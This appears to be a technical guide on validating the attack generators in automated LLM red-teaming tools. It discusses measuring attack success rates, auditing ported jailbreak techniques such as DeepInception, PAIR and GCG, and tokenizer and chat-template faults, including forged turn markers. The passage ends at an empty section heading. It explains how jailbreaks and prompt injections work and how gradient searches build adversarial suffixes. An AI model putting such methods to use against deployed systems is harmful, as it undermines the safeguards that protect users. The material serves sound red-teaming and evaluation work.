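# How to validate the attack generators used in automated red-teaming tools

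## What an attack generator does and what can be wrong with it

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. When the system is a language model or an application built on one, the attacks are mostly text. A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows an outsider's orders. Researchers have published hundreds of jailbreak and prompt injection techniques. Automated red-teaming tools implement these techniques in code, run them against a system, and report how often they succeed.

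A low success rate is harder to interpret than a high one, which anyone can check fairly easily by reading the responses that counted as successes. When a test finds no violation, either the system resisted the attack or the tool failed to exploit a weakness that was there, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GreyZone*. They ran four tools (PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam) on 46 attack scenarios in 10 open-source applications, and looked for violations in the applications' own records instead of relying on the tools' reports. No tool succeeded in more than 25.4% of its runs. Together the four produced a violation in 18 of the 46 scenarios. For the other 28, the result alone doesn't show whether the application was secure.

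### One request through a tool

An automated red-teaming tool starts with a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email, called the base request. The attack generator turns it into one or more inputs meant to make the target, which is the model or application under attack, comply. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, decides whether the target's answer counts as a success. The tool repeats this process for every base request in its set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base requests with at least one success.

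*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes this path in symbols. A transformation τ turns the base request P into a new prompt P′. The target L returns a response R = L(P′), and the judge J(R; P) gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge compares the response with the original request P because a judge that saw only the disguised P′ might treat the response as an answer to a harmless story. The attack may also use a model and a judge during its search, and the notation allows these to differ from the L and J that produce the final figure.

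Many attacks make several attempts at each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula for that case, with n requests and at most k attempts at each:

ASR = (number of requests for which at least one attempt has J = 1) / n

The formula lets an attack stop early, once a response has passed.

Tools divide the path differently. The table matches the parts of PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit, with those described in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* and Promptfoo's *Architecture*.

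| Part | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base requests | seed datasets | inside the probes | plugins |
| Attack generator | attacks and converters | probes and buffs | strategies |
| Connection to the target | targets | generators | targets |
| Judge | scorers | detectors | evaluation engine |

In garak, "generator" means the connection to the target, not the attack generator. garak also collects five responses to each prompt by default and prints its results as counts of responses, so its failure rate is not an ASR in the sense above.

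*OpenRT* (2026), another framework, has a keyword judge that quickly detects refusals and a model judge that scores each response from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack succeeds when the score reaches a threshold that the user sets. With the same attack and target, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 can only raise the success rate. According to *AMT-X* (2026), PyRIT and garak package named techniques but use generic judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. A port can therefore implement a technique exactly as its paper describes and still have its success rate measured by a different standard from the paper's.

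### Kinds of attack generator

The simplest generators put every request into the same fixed template or encode it, for instance in Base64. They don't search, so a mistake in the template spoils every attempt. With repeated sampling, the generator draws many random variants of a request, and the attack succeeds if any one of them works. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into runnable code. Of these attacks, 16 build a prompt in a single pass, without searching over candidates.

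In a rewriting loop, a helper model uses the target's last response, often with a judge's score, to write the next attempt. PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, are widely copied examples. Multi-turn attacks, such as Crescendo, approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation. *AJAR* (2026) reports that many of these attacks fail because poor attempts stay in the transcript and make the target more resistant in later turns. A port that doesn't remove refused turns may therefore do much worse than the original, even if it contains every original prompt.

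Gradient search needs access to the model's weights. It calculates which changes to the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) would make a compliant answer more likely, and repeats this many times. The best-known method is GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a string of 20 tokens, and still finds gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

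The newest kind of attack generator is a model trained to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's model of the same name, which was trained by reinforcement learning against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time. Before training it, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker model use the same number of queries either for independent attempts or for successive ones, each made with the target's earlier answers in view. The successive attempts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries. So if a port of a rewriting loop loses the target's answers, it will still run without crashing, but it will only sample independent attempts and will succeed less often.

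None of these kinds is best against every target. In tests by Fang and colleagues, sampling attacks had an average success rate of 50.9% on GPT-5.1, compared with 26.8% for loops that query the target. On the older GPT-4, the loops did better, averaging 71.5% compared with 45.0% for sampling.

### Fidelity and strength

Fidelity is how closely an implementation follows the technique it is named after. Strength is how reliably the attack finds the target's weaknesses. The ports that Fang and colleagues built include every combination of high or low fidelity and high or low strength, though people tend to assume that one quality brings the other.

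Their port of a past-tense rewriting attack was faithful and performed strongly on GPT-4o, scoring 83.9% compared with 88.0% in the original paper. It also behaved much like the original code on the three requests where they compared the two attempt by attempt.

DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, shows that a faithful copy of an attack can still be weak. The port scored 16 out of 16 in a manual fidelity audit, and its success rate on GPT-4 was 42.0%, close to the paper's 41.6%. On GPT-5.1 its success rate was 0%. The audit suggests that a coding fault didn't cause this result. Nor does the result show that GPT-5.1 is robust, since another attack in the same collection reached 94% on that model. An attack's strength depends on the target, so a technique can become ineffective on a different model even when the code is unchanged.

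A port can also outperform the original attack because it differs from it. SATA-MLM, which masks key words in a request and has the target fill them in, scored 88% as a port, compared with 68% in the original paper. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to stronger retries and a steadier focus on the main masked word. The higher score is welcome to someone who only wants to find weaknesses, but it is 20 points off as a measure of how well the published technique works.

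The remaining combination, unfaithful and weak, is the one people fear. When the agents built a multi-turn attack called GTA from the paper alone, their version scored 48.6 points lower than the one they built with access to the original code.

### Four explanations of a low success rate

When a tool reports a 3% attack success rate, the target may be robust, the attack code may be faulty, the technique may be weak, its budget (the attempts, queries or computing time it may use) may be too small, or the judge may have missed successes. More than one of these can be true at once, and a faulty attack combined with a lenient judge can even produce a believable rate.

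When an attack fails, comparing tools can sometimes rule out the target's robustness as the explanation. One scenario in *GreyZone* asks the attacker to steer a trading agent into buying a particular asset. PyRIT and Dreadnode each succeeded in two of three runs, while Promptfoo and DeepTeam each failed in all three. The successes show that the agent was vulnerable, so the failures are not evidence that it is robust. It is less clear whether the failures show a weakness in Promptfoo and DeepTeam, because an attack that works one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

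Bugs in attack code can go unnoticed for years, even in widely used software. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examined a standard attack on image classifiers, which alters a picture step by step until the classifier mislabels it. In the four most-used Python libraries, the code returned the picture from the last step even if it no longer fooled the classifier, so the software discarded working examples from earlier steps and reported a failure. Delivery can also fail. Zhou and colleagues point out that a timeout, or an input that never reached the target, does not show that the target resisted the attack.

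Attacks run with small budgets have long made defences look stronger than they are. Pintor and colleagues mention two defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of that image attack. For language models, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence and given ample computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a US government test, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately limited PAIR to nine responses per request and say they do not aim to reproduce the original scores, but a reader who sees only "PAIR" in a results table will not know that.

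In the same study, DeepInception's success rate was 0% under one automated judge and 37% under another. Part of the problem is how to define success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so a response may comply but be useless.

### A port that stops after one attempt

Suppose a technique allows 20 rewrites of each request, and each rewrite succeeds with probability 0.05. If the attempts are independent, the technique succeeds on 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of requests. If someone ports it to a new tool and a misplaced return statement ends the loop after the first rewrite, the measured success rate drops to 5%.

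Its log looks normal. For 100 base requests, it contains 100 well-formed rewrites, 100 answers from the target and 100 verdicts, with no errors. About five of the verdicts are successes, and those successes are real. A reader who didn't expect a 64% success rate would conclude that the target resists attacks well.

Counting calls to the target reveals the fault. A correct version that stops at its first success makes 12.8 attempts per request on average, or about 1,280 calls in total, while the broken port makes 100. But this check can miss a port that makes all 20 attempts and passes only the last answer to the judge, as the image libraries did with their last picture. That port makes 2,000 calls and still reports 5%.

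Trying the port on a few requests may not reveal its errors. Fang and colleagues warn that small deviations in a prompt or in control flow can "evade spot-check execution". In their own comparison for the past-tense attack, which allows 20 rewrites by default, the original code succeeded at its first rewrite on two of the three requests and failed at all 20 on the third. It would have had the same three outcomes if it had been limited to a single rewrite.

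Some requests are much easier to break than others, so real attempts are not independent, as the sum assumes they are. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which gives the original results for that attack, reports a success rate on GPT-4o of 57% with one rewrite and 88% with 20. If every request had the same 57% chance at each attempt, 20 attempts would have broken practically all of them, but the gains often flattened after about 10. A port that stopped at one rewrite would report 57% here, 31 points too low, and few people would find that figure suspicious.

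If attempts succeed 5% of the time on average, and the attempts at any one request are independent of each other, 20 rewrites per request can raise the success rate to at most 64%. But if five requests in 100 always work and the rest never do, 20 rewrites succeed no more often than one. The broken port and the correct one then have the same 5% success rate, so no comparison of success rates can expose the fault.

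### The order of the checks

The easiest checks come first because the later ones depend on them. For example, comparing a generator's success rate with a paper's means little until successes are counted the same way for both.

1. Read the code beside the paper, and read a sample of the attacks it generates. This should catch missing steps, loops that end early and inputs that are visibly garbled.
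2. Test the templates, the tokens and the helper models automatically. Here the quarry is damage too small or too rare to see by eye, and helper models that refuse to write the attack.
3. Settle the judge and the counting rule. This catches successes that the tool misses or invents, and rates that rest on different numbers of attempts.
4. Run the port against the reference implementation (the code released by the technique's authors, or another version accepted as correct) and against the paper's results. Departures in defaults and control flow that survived the reading should show up at this point.
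5. Run a positive control, a target known to have the weakness. An attack that fails here is broken or far too feeble, whatever its code looks like.
6. Run it on a panel of reference models, from easy to hard. This catches an attack that works only on the easiest targets, and it gives later results something to stand against.
7. Compare it with the strongest attacks known for the target. Only this step exposes a faithful, correctly coded copy of a technique that is too weak for the job.
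8. Repeat the tests before the attack enters the tool and after every change to the code, the helper models or the judge, to catch an attack that used to work.

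## Reviewing the code and the generated attacks by eye

Reading takes the least effort of any check on an attack generator, and it requires no target. A reviewer reads the code beside the paper that describes the technique, then reads a sample of the attacks it produces. Each reading catches faults that the other misses. For example, a misplaced return statement that breaks a loop is easy to see in the code, but the attacks the loop sends all look normal. If a helper model refuses to write attacks, it fills the outputs with apologies even though the code looks correct.

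### From the paper to lines of code

The reviewer first lists, from the paper alone, everything that could change how the attack behaves: the steps in order, the exact wording of every prompt and template, the default value of every parameter, the stopping rule, and the rule for choosing among candidates. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, a well-documented example of such a review, Fang and colleagues tell their planning agent to read the appendices in full, because authors often put essential prompts there. The agent must also check any notebooks in the released code for default values.

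The reviewer then finds the line of code that implements each item and records any difference. Here is part of such a record for an imagined port of a technique that allows 20 rewrites per request.

| Item | In the paper | In the port | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A helper model rewrites the base request | lines 40–58 | none |
| Prompt | Instruction with six examples (appendix) | line 12 | two examples missing |
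| Default | Helper model's temperature is 1 | line 9 | temperature is 0, so the rewrites barely vary |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success or after 20 rewrites | line 71 | loop returns after one rewrite |
| Selection rule | The judge scores every response | line 80 | the judge scores only the last response |

Any one of the last three departures would leave the attack with little more than one real chance per request, without causing an error message.

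Error-handling code deserves special attention. Fang and colleagues forbid their coding agent from substituting a value when a call to a language model fails. Suppose an attack ranks its candidates by score, and the port assigns 0.5 whenever the scoring call fails. If the scoring model is unavailable, every candidate gets 0.5 and the scores no longer guide the search, but the run still finishes.

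The code may contradict the paper, omit something the paper describes, or include a choice the paper doesn't mention. The reviewer has to decide which source to follow when they contradict each other, and write new code when something is missing. For a choice the paper doesn't mention, the reviewer only has to note the choice and the reason for it. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compare 36 machine-learning papers with their released code along these lines. The agents recorded 238 contradictions, 44 missing implementations and 11 choices that the papers didn't mention. No human validated those counts, but they suggest that released code often differs from its paper.

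Checking the code for each step in the paper can't reveal behaviour that the paper never mentions, such as an extra retry or a filter that drops some candidates. To find such behaviour, the reviewer has to go through the code and check whether the paper describes each thing it does. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 language models on 92 real discrepancies between papers and code. The two best models each found 46.7%. Models most easily noticed steps missing from the code, and had the most trouble with code that the paper did not describe.

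*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same 92 cases to test reading in both directions. A single agent running on GPT-5.4 found 58.7% of the discrepancies, and a team of agents that read in both directions found 80.4%. A simpler two-way team found 75.0%, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong. Some of its agents flagged trivial code details. Others read a specific design into a vague sentence and then faulted the code for lacking it, a mistake that human reviewers can make too.

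Even the better team missed 18 of the 92. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider misses worse than false alarms, because a person can check and dismiss a false alarm, while a miss goes unnoticed and gives false assurance. Their collection leaves out ordinary bugs, and neither study measured human reviewers, so 80% is not an estimate of what a careful person would find in attack code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also found that models did worse as the paper and code got longer, which is a reason to separate the attack's own logic from the surrounding scaffolding before the review. In DeepInception's released code, the core is 18 lines out of 536. QueryAttack, which turns requests into something like a database query, has a core of 938 lines, which takes a long time to read closely.

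### When the paper and the released code disagree

When a paper and its released code conflict, Wang and colleagues follow the setup stated in the paper. They record where the conflict appears in both sources and which results it could affect. In one of their cases, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 and the released code uses 0.001. Fang and colleagues are less consistent. Their auditing agent must flag a port that departs from the released code, unless the paper clearly overrides that code. A later repair step, for ports that score far below the results in their papers, follows the released code in every conflict.

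There is a case for following either the paper or the code. Readers know the technique from the paper, and its authors may have changed the code since publication. But the code is more likely to be what produced the published numbers, and papers contain misprints, which Wang and colleagues found among the causes of failed reproductions. The revision history can sometimes settle which to use. For one paper, Wang and colleagues' agents found a revision of the repository that matched the published architecture and took the missing settings from it.

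A reasonable rule for porting an attack is to follow the paper where it is explicit, use the released code where the paper leaves something unspecified, and record every conflict between them. If a conflict could change the success rate, the safest approach is to implement both versions, with a setting to switch between them, and run both. A reader can see that two values differ by a factor of ten, but Wang and colleagues point out that only a controlled comparison shows how the difference affects the results.

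*SciCoQA* doesn't count a wrong default as a discrepancy if the user can set the paper's value. Red-teaming tools need a stricter standard, because many users will never change the defaults, and a wrong default means they run a different attack from the one in the paper.

### The auditor in Jailbreak Foundry

Fang and colleagues divide the work among three AI agents. A planner reads the paper and any released code and writes a detailed plan, a coder implements the plan, and an auditor compares the code with the plan line by line. The auditor accepts a port only at 100% fidelity, which requires every step in the right order, the prompts as described, matching parameter names, types and defaults, and correct formulas. The port must also include any limits on attempts, restarts and retries that are part of the attack. The auditor rejects a port for a single wrong default or an undocumented addition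 that changes behaviour.

After a rejection, the coder revises the port and the auditor checks every earlier complaint, re-examines 20 to 30% of the parts it had passed, and searches for faults it had missed. Human reviewers would benefit from doing the same, since a repair in one place can break something in another. But the pipeline allows only a fixed number of rounds. When they run out, it keeps the best candidate so far, according to Fang and colleagues' conference slides. A port can therefore enter the collection without the auditor's acceptance.

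The auditor checks the code against the plan, without reading the paper or running the code. It is told to accept a difference from the paper if the code matches the plan. The coder's test script only has to finish on at least one request without crashing, which rules out little beyond crashes.

A mistake in the plan can therefore survive the audit. When Fang and colleagues used a different model, Kimi-K2.5, as the planner and kept the auditor, the success rate of their port of GTA, a multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, it was 94%. A reviewer who works from a colleague's summary of the paper runs the same risk. Reviewers should check the list of requirements against the paper before using it to check the code.

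### Four manual audits

Fang and colleagues also audited four ports by hand against the released code, one from each of their families of search. DeepInception fills a fixed template, ReNeLLM samples random rewrites, ABJ revises its prompt after the target answers, and TrojFill adapts from one attempt to the next without using the target's answers. They scored each port on eight criteria, giving 2 points if it was faithful, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 0 for a mismatch. Criteria that did not apply also got 2 points.

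| Criterion | DeepInception | ABJ | ReNeLLM | TrojFill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control flow | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Search and budget | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parameters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selection and scoring | 2 | n/a | 2 | 2 |
| State kept between attempts | n/a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsupported additions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 16 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

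A port passed if it did not score zero on any of the first seven criteria and had no additions that changed its behaviour. All four ports passed. The standard is fairly low, since a port with a minor discrepancy on every criterion would score 8 and still pass.

The notes behind the scores are more useful than the totals. The original ABJ used a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the port uses GPT-4o mini by default. The port's test for success matches the original's at the default setting of one sample, but differs if a user asks for several. The ReNeLLM port fixes the temperature at 0.5, while the original draws a new one for each call. Fang and colleagues treat these differences as minor. They may be right, but reading the code can't establish that. The ReNeLLM port succeeded 13.5 points more often than its paper reports, and nothing in the audit explains why.

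Four audits are a small sample of 30 ports. All four attacks had released code to compare with, so the audits provide no evidence about the eight that the agents built from a paper alone. They also left out ISA, the port whose results fell furthest below those in its paper. Even if Fang and colleagues had drawn the four at random, all four would have passed about 7% of the time if 14 of the 30 ports were unfaithful.

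### Three traces and fifty prompts

A trace records each attempt in order, so it can show details that a final verdict leaves out. Fang and colleagues compared their port of the past-tense attack with the original code on three requests. All three verdicts matched, but for one successful attack the port took three rewrites and the original took one.

That small difference shows that the port keeps trying after a refusal and stops once it succeeds. Its 20 failed rewrites on another request show that it uses its whole budget when nothing works. The traces therefore rule out a loop that ends after one attempt, but not a fault that appears only on certain kinds of request or one that makes each rewrite slightly weaker.

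Fang and colleagues also checked the form of the prompts. QueryAttack is supposed to produce prompts with a fixed, query-like structure, and all 50 prompts they examined had it. If the 50 were a random sample, a true rate of malformed prompts above about 6% would be unlikely. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the prompts came from the port or the original code. If they came from the original, the check shows only that the original works as intended. In their slides, Fang and colleagues describe all these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof".

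### What the auditor adds

Fang and colleagues tested whether auditing matters by running the pipeline on three attacks without the auditor. The success rate fell by 2.0 points for GTA, 16.4 for ReNeLLM and 5.2 for PUZZLED, an attack that hides words of the request in word puzzles.

Each of these figures comes from a single run. The rates without the auditor and the other twelve rates in the same set of experiments are all even percentages, which suggests that each run used 50 requests. If so, the loss for GTA is a single request, and the standard error of ReNeLLM's 56.0% is about 7 points from the choice of requests alone. The agents would probably also write somewhat different code on another run. The ReNeLLM result is decent evidence that the auditor caught something, but chance could easily account for the other two results.

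The experiment also measures how strong each port's attacks are, not how closely the port reproduces the original. ReNeLLM's paper reports a success rate of 58.9%, which is closer to the unaudited port's 56.0% than to the audited port's 72.4%. Auditing seems to have made the attack stronger, but the success rates don't show that it made the port more faithful.

### How many generated attacks to read

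Reading outputs reveals some of what reading code misses, because it shows what the code and the helper model did on real requests. The sample should come from the text the target received, since code that runs after a good prompt is generated can still damage it.

The number of outputs to read depends on how rare a fault the reviewer wants to catch. If a fault affects a share f of outputs, a random sample of n contains at least one faulty output with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. A sample of twenty therefore has about an 88% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of outputs, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects 1%.

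| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 20 | Chance of seeing it in 50 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 96% | over 99% | 19 |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 299 |

For rare faults, the last column is close to 3 divided by the share. By the same arithmetic, twenty good outputs in a row are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a fault in nearly 14% of all outputs.

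These figures assume that the reader recognises every fault on sight. If a fault affects 15% of outputs and the reader notices it only half the time, the chance of catching it in 20 outputs drops from 96% to 79%. The figures also assume a random sample. The first 20 requests in a file are often on similar subjects, and 20 rewrites of one request are weak evidence about the others. A sample from a log that keeps only successful attempts is worse, because it leaves out the outputs most likely to be faulty.

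If the generator has separate branches, it is worth sampling outputs from each. Suppose one of ten equally common templates is broken. A random sample of 20 outputs has a 12% chance of including none from that template, while a sample of two outputs from each template always includes it. It is also worth sampling from each language and category of harm, and from late turns of a conversation.

### What to look for

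The reviewer should read each attack beside its base request, mainly to check that it still asks for the same thing. A helper model may soften a request for working instructions into a question about history or prevention, which the target will answer without revealing any weakness. If the attack encodes or scrambles the request, the reviewer has to decode a few examples and compare them with the originals.

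Refusals by the helper model are easy to spot when an apology appears in place of the attack, but harder when the helper follows the required format without writing a real attack, as *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports of some models. How the refusals are spread across requests matters as well as how many there are. If a helper refuses 15% of rewrites at random, an attack with 20 rewrites still has about 17 good ones. If it refuses every rewrite for 15% of the requests, the attack never reaches the target on those requests, which are likely to be the most harmful ones in the set.

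Empty outputs, unfilled placeholders, text that breaks off in the middle and repeated outputs usually point to a fault in the code. If all 20 rewrites of a request are identical, the temperature may be set to zero, or a cache may be returning the first answer every time. The reviewer can spot repeats only by comparing attempts at the same request, so they should read every attempt for at least a few requests as well as single attempts for many.

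The target's answers are worth reading too. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. They then read 50 answers from one of the targets and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the target treated the prompt as a translation exercise. The prompts were correctly translated, so reading them alone would not have revealed the problem.

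### Why plausible attacks can be weak

An attack can pass this whole inspection and still fail, as the faithful DeepInception port did against GPT-5.1. The traces from the past-tense port show the same problem within a single request. The target refused the first two rewrites and answered the third. All three were fluent past-tense questions on the same subject, and a reader would have had no good reason to pick the third as the one that would work.

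Gradient search often produces strings that look like gibberish, so strange-looking text is not a sign of failure. A reader can't tell an optimised string from a random one. Reading can reveal that an output is broken, but confirming that it works requires running it against a target. Even a careful reader will miss some damage, because two prompts that look identical on screen can reach the model as different tokens.

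## Testing templates, tokens and helper models

A chat template and a tokenizer convert the prompt that a reviewer reads into the numbers that a language model receives. A reviewer who reads only the prompt can miss a fault in either. Helper models fail in ways that are easy to miss in a small sample of outputs. Automatic tests suit both problems because they can check every request.

### From a message to tokens

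A tokenizer encodes text by splitting it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replacing each token with its number. Decoding turns the numbers back into text. *FragToken* (2026) explains that encoding follows merge rules that produce one standard sequence for each text, while decoding only joins the pieces, so several sequences can decode to the same text. In an example from *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Llama 3's tokenizer encodes "tokenization" as [token][ization], but [token][iza][tion] decodes to the same word.

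Different tokenizations of the same text are different inputs to the model. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a small Llama model assigned to the phrase "natural language processing". It was 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ when they encoded the phrase normally, and about 30 million times lower when they encoded the final "g" separately.

The input to a chat model must also identify the role behind each message: user, assistant, or system, which is for the developer's standing instructions. The chat template turns a list of messages into one sequence, with special tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows that two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, need different markers. It warns that the models would perform drastically worse with the wrong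 ones.

### Faults in the chat template

Companies that host models usually apply the template themselves, but a tool that runs a model locally has to apply it correctly. One common mistake is to add special tokens twice, once with the template and again with the tokenizer. A forum post by irvingjr, *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, contains code that does this. Another common mistake is to leave out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. According to Hugging Face, the model may then continue the user's message instead of answering it.

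A tool can also produce unrealistic attacks if it encodes markers in the attack text differently from the real service. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, found that one model's assistant marker became a single control token by default, but six ordinary tokens when he changed one setting. If the tool uses the default and the service uses the other setting, the tool's attacks can forge a turn in the conversation, which no real user could do.

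Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran GCG, the gradient attack, on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests and varied the setup in ways a careful researcher might.

| Chat template | Token filter | Model weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
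| Meta's recommended | the usual one | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | strict, but non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | strict | rounded to 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large to be. The highest rate came from a template that Meta, the model's developer, does not recommend, so a template fault doesn't always make an attack look weaker.

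A good test for the template uses a short harmless conversation with a system message and two user turns. The tester writes down the token sequence that the model's developer specifies and checks that the tool produces exactly the same token IDs. Comparing decoded text is not enough, since decoding often hides special tokens and spaces. The library's own template can also be wrong. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from Beyer's group for testing attacks on language models, corrected several library templates that differed from the developers' versions.

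### Token sequences that nobody can type

Gradient attacks work on token numbers and can find sequences that no typed text produces. GCG reaches one as follows.

1. The program lays out the input as token numbers: the template's markers, the base request, a suffix of filler tokens, and the opening of a compliant reply.
2. At each step of the search, it tries several hundred suffixes that each differ from the current one by a single token, and keeps the best.
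3. Suppose a replacement leaves [token][iza][tion] in the suffix. The model receives those three tokens, and the attack's score depends on them.
4. The tool decodes the suffix and reports a prompt containing "tokenization". Anyone who types that prompt sends [token][ization], which the search never tested.

The usual safeguard is to decode each candidate suffix, encode the text again, and discard the candidate if any token ID has changed. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a popular implementation of the attack, does this by default.

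But the program checks the suffix alone, and tokens can also merge across its edges. Xu and colleagues note that in Python code the characters "():" can form a single token. Suppose the request ends in "()" and the suffix begins with ":". The colon passes the round trip because by itself it encodes to the same token. But when a user types the whole prompt, the tokenizer merges the colon with the brackets before it, and the model receives a different token sequence. Tokens can also merge where the end of the suffix meets the template.

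In English, a space before the suffix usually keeps the suffix from merging with the text before it, because most tokenizers split text just before each space. Attacks written as code have less protection. For six of the seven tokenizers Xu and colleagues examined, at least half of the punctuation boundaries in code fell inside a longer token.

*AdversariaLLM* encodes the whole conversation at once and checks the full sequence. Over 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG's, a difference of 1.7 percentage points that the paper rounds to 2%. The additional rejections averaged only about four per run but occurred in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were unreachable.

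These figures count candidates rather than final results, so they don't mean that 94% of the reported attacks were invalid. The effect on the success rate also depends on how the tool delivers the attack. A tool that feeds token numbers straight to the model can record a success that no user could reproduce, but the same attack will fail if the tool sends it as text.

The filter can also let a bad candidate through. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GCG keeps all the candidates if every one fails the round trip. The test should therefore cover the final prompt as well as the search. The tester sends the prompt as text, by the route a user would take, and compares the resulting token IDs with those the search scored.

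### One missing space

*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenization corrections raised the attack success rate by "up to 28%" on some models, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. An earlier experiment by Beyer and colleagues suggests it is percentage points. They ran GCG on Llama 2 7B, the model for which *AdversariaLLM* plots its gain, and corrected a single token. The success rate rose from 63% to 91%. They call this difference 28%, although the relative increase is 44%.

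Llama 2 starts every reply with a space token, which the tokenizer doesn't add to the compliant opening that GCG targets. Without this token, GCG wastes much of its search trying to make the model produce a word where it almost always puts a space. Decoding removes the space, so the faulty and corrected openings look the same on screen.

The stricter filter probably contributed much less to the gain. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, changing only the filter moved the success rate from 78% to 77%.

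Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the tokens of the attack's desired opening with those the model actually produces. The tester can ask the model a harmless question, look at the first few token IDs of the reply, and check that the desired opening starts the same way. The tester has to repeat this check when moving the attack to a new model. Gray Swan AI's code has an option to add a space before the opening, but it is off by default.

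### Batched generation

To save time, tools often run prompts through a model in batches. Since the prompts differ in length, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, which the model should ignore. If the model always picks the most likely next token, its answer to a prompt should not depend on the other prompts in the batch, apart from small rounding effects.

*AdversariaLLM* found much larger differences than rounding would explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard library function exactly reproduced the answer from a single-prompt run in 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the toolbox's own function.

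A second comparison, over six models, counted how many tokens matched before the answers diverged. The average was 22 with the standard function and 56 with the new one. One safety-trained model diverged almost at the first token with the standard function and after about 110 with the new one. Phi-3-mini did slightly worse with the new function, falling from 54.5 tokens to 45.6.

*AdversariaLLM* doesn't measure how much this fault alone changes success rates. Two differently worded answers will often get the same verdict, but a difference in the first few words is more worrying because a refusal usually shows there. The tester can check for an effect by running 50 prompts one at a time and then in a batch, and comparing both the tokens and the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the batched results are unreliable.

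### Encodings and fixed prompts

Attacks that encode the request are the easiest to test. For Base64, the tester encodes each base request, decodes the result, and checks that it matches the original exactly. The test set should include accented letters, quotation marks, line breaks and very long requests, which are the most likely to break. The tester should decode the text that the target received, because it may contain extra backslashes or be cut off. For transformations that can't be reversed, such as random misspelling, the tester can fix the random seed and compare the output with a stored example that a person has checked.

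The target may be unable to decode a message even if the encoding passes a round-trip test perfectly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models with its own experiments, ran 16 attacks on six hosted models and five small open-weight ones. In 4.2% of cases for the hosted models and 20.3% for the small ones, the model answered a request harmfully when asked directly but not after the attack had rewritten it. Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of the direct requests but only 24.8% of the attacked ones. In some matched cases, the model had failed to understand the transformed prompt. Sending a few harmless questions through the same encoding will show whether the target can read it.

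To test a fixed template, the tester fills it with a harmless sentence and checks that every character matches the version in the paper or the original code. Small differences can matter a great deal, even when a reviewer could read both versions and see nothing wrong with either. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites results for CodeAttack, which hides a request in program code. On Claude 2, the attack succeeded 24% of the time when the code was in Python and 74% when it was in Go.

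### Loops and scripted targets

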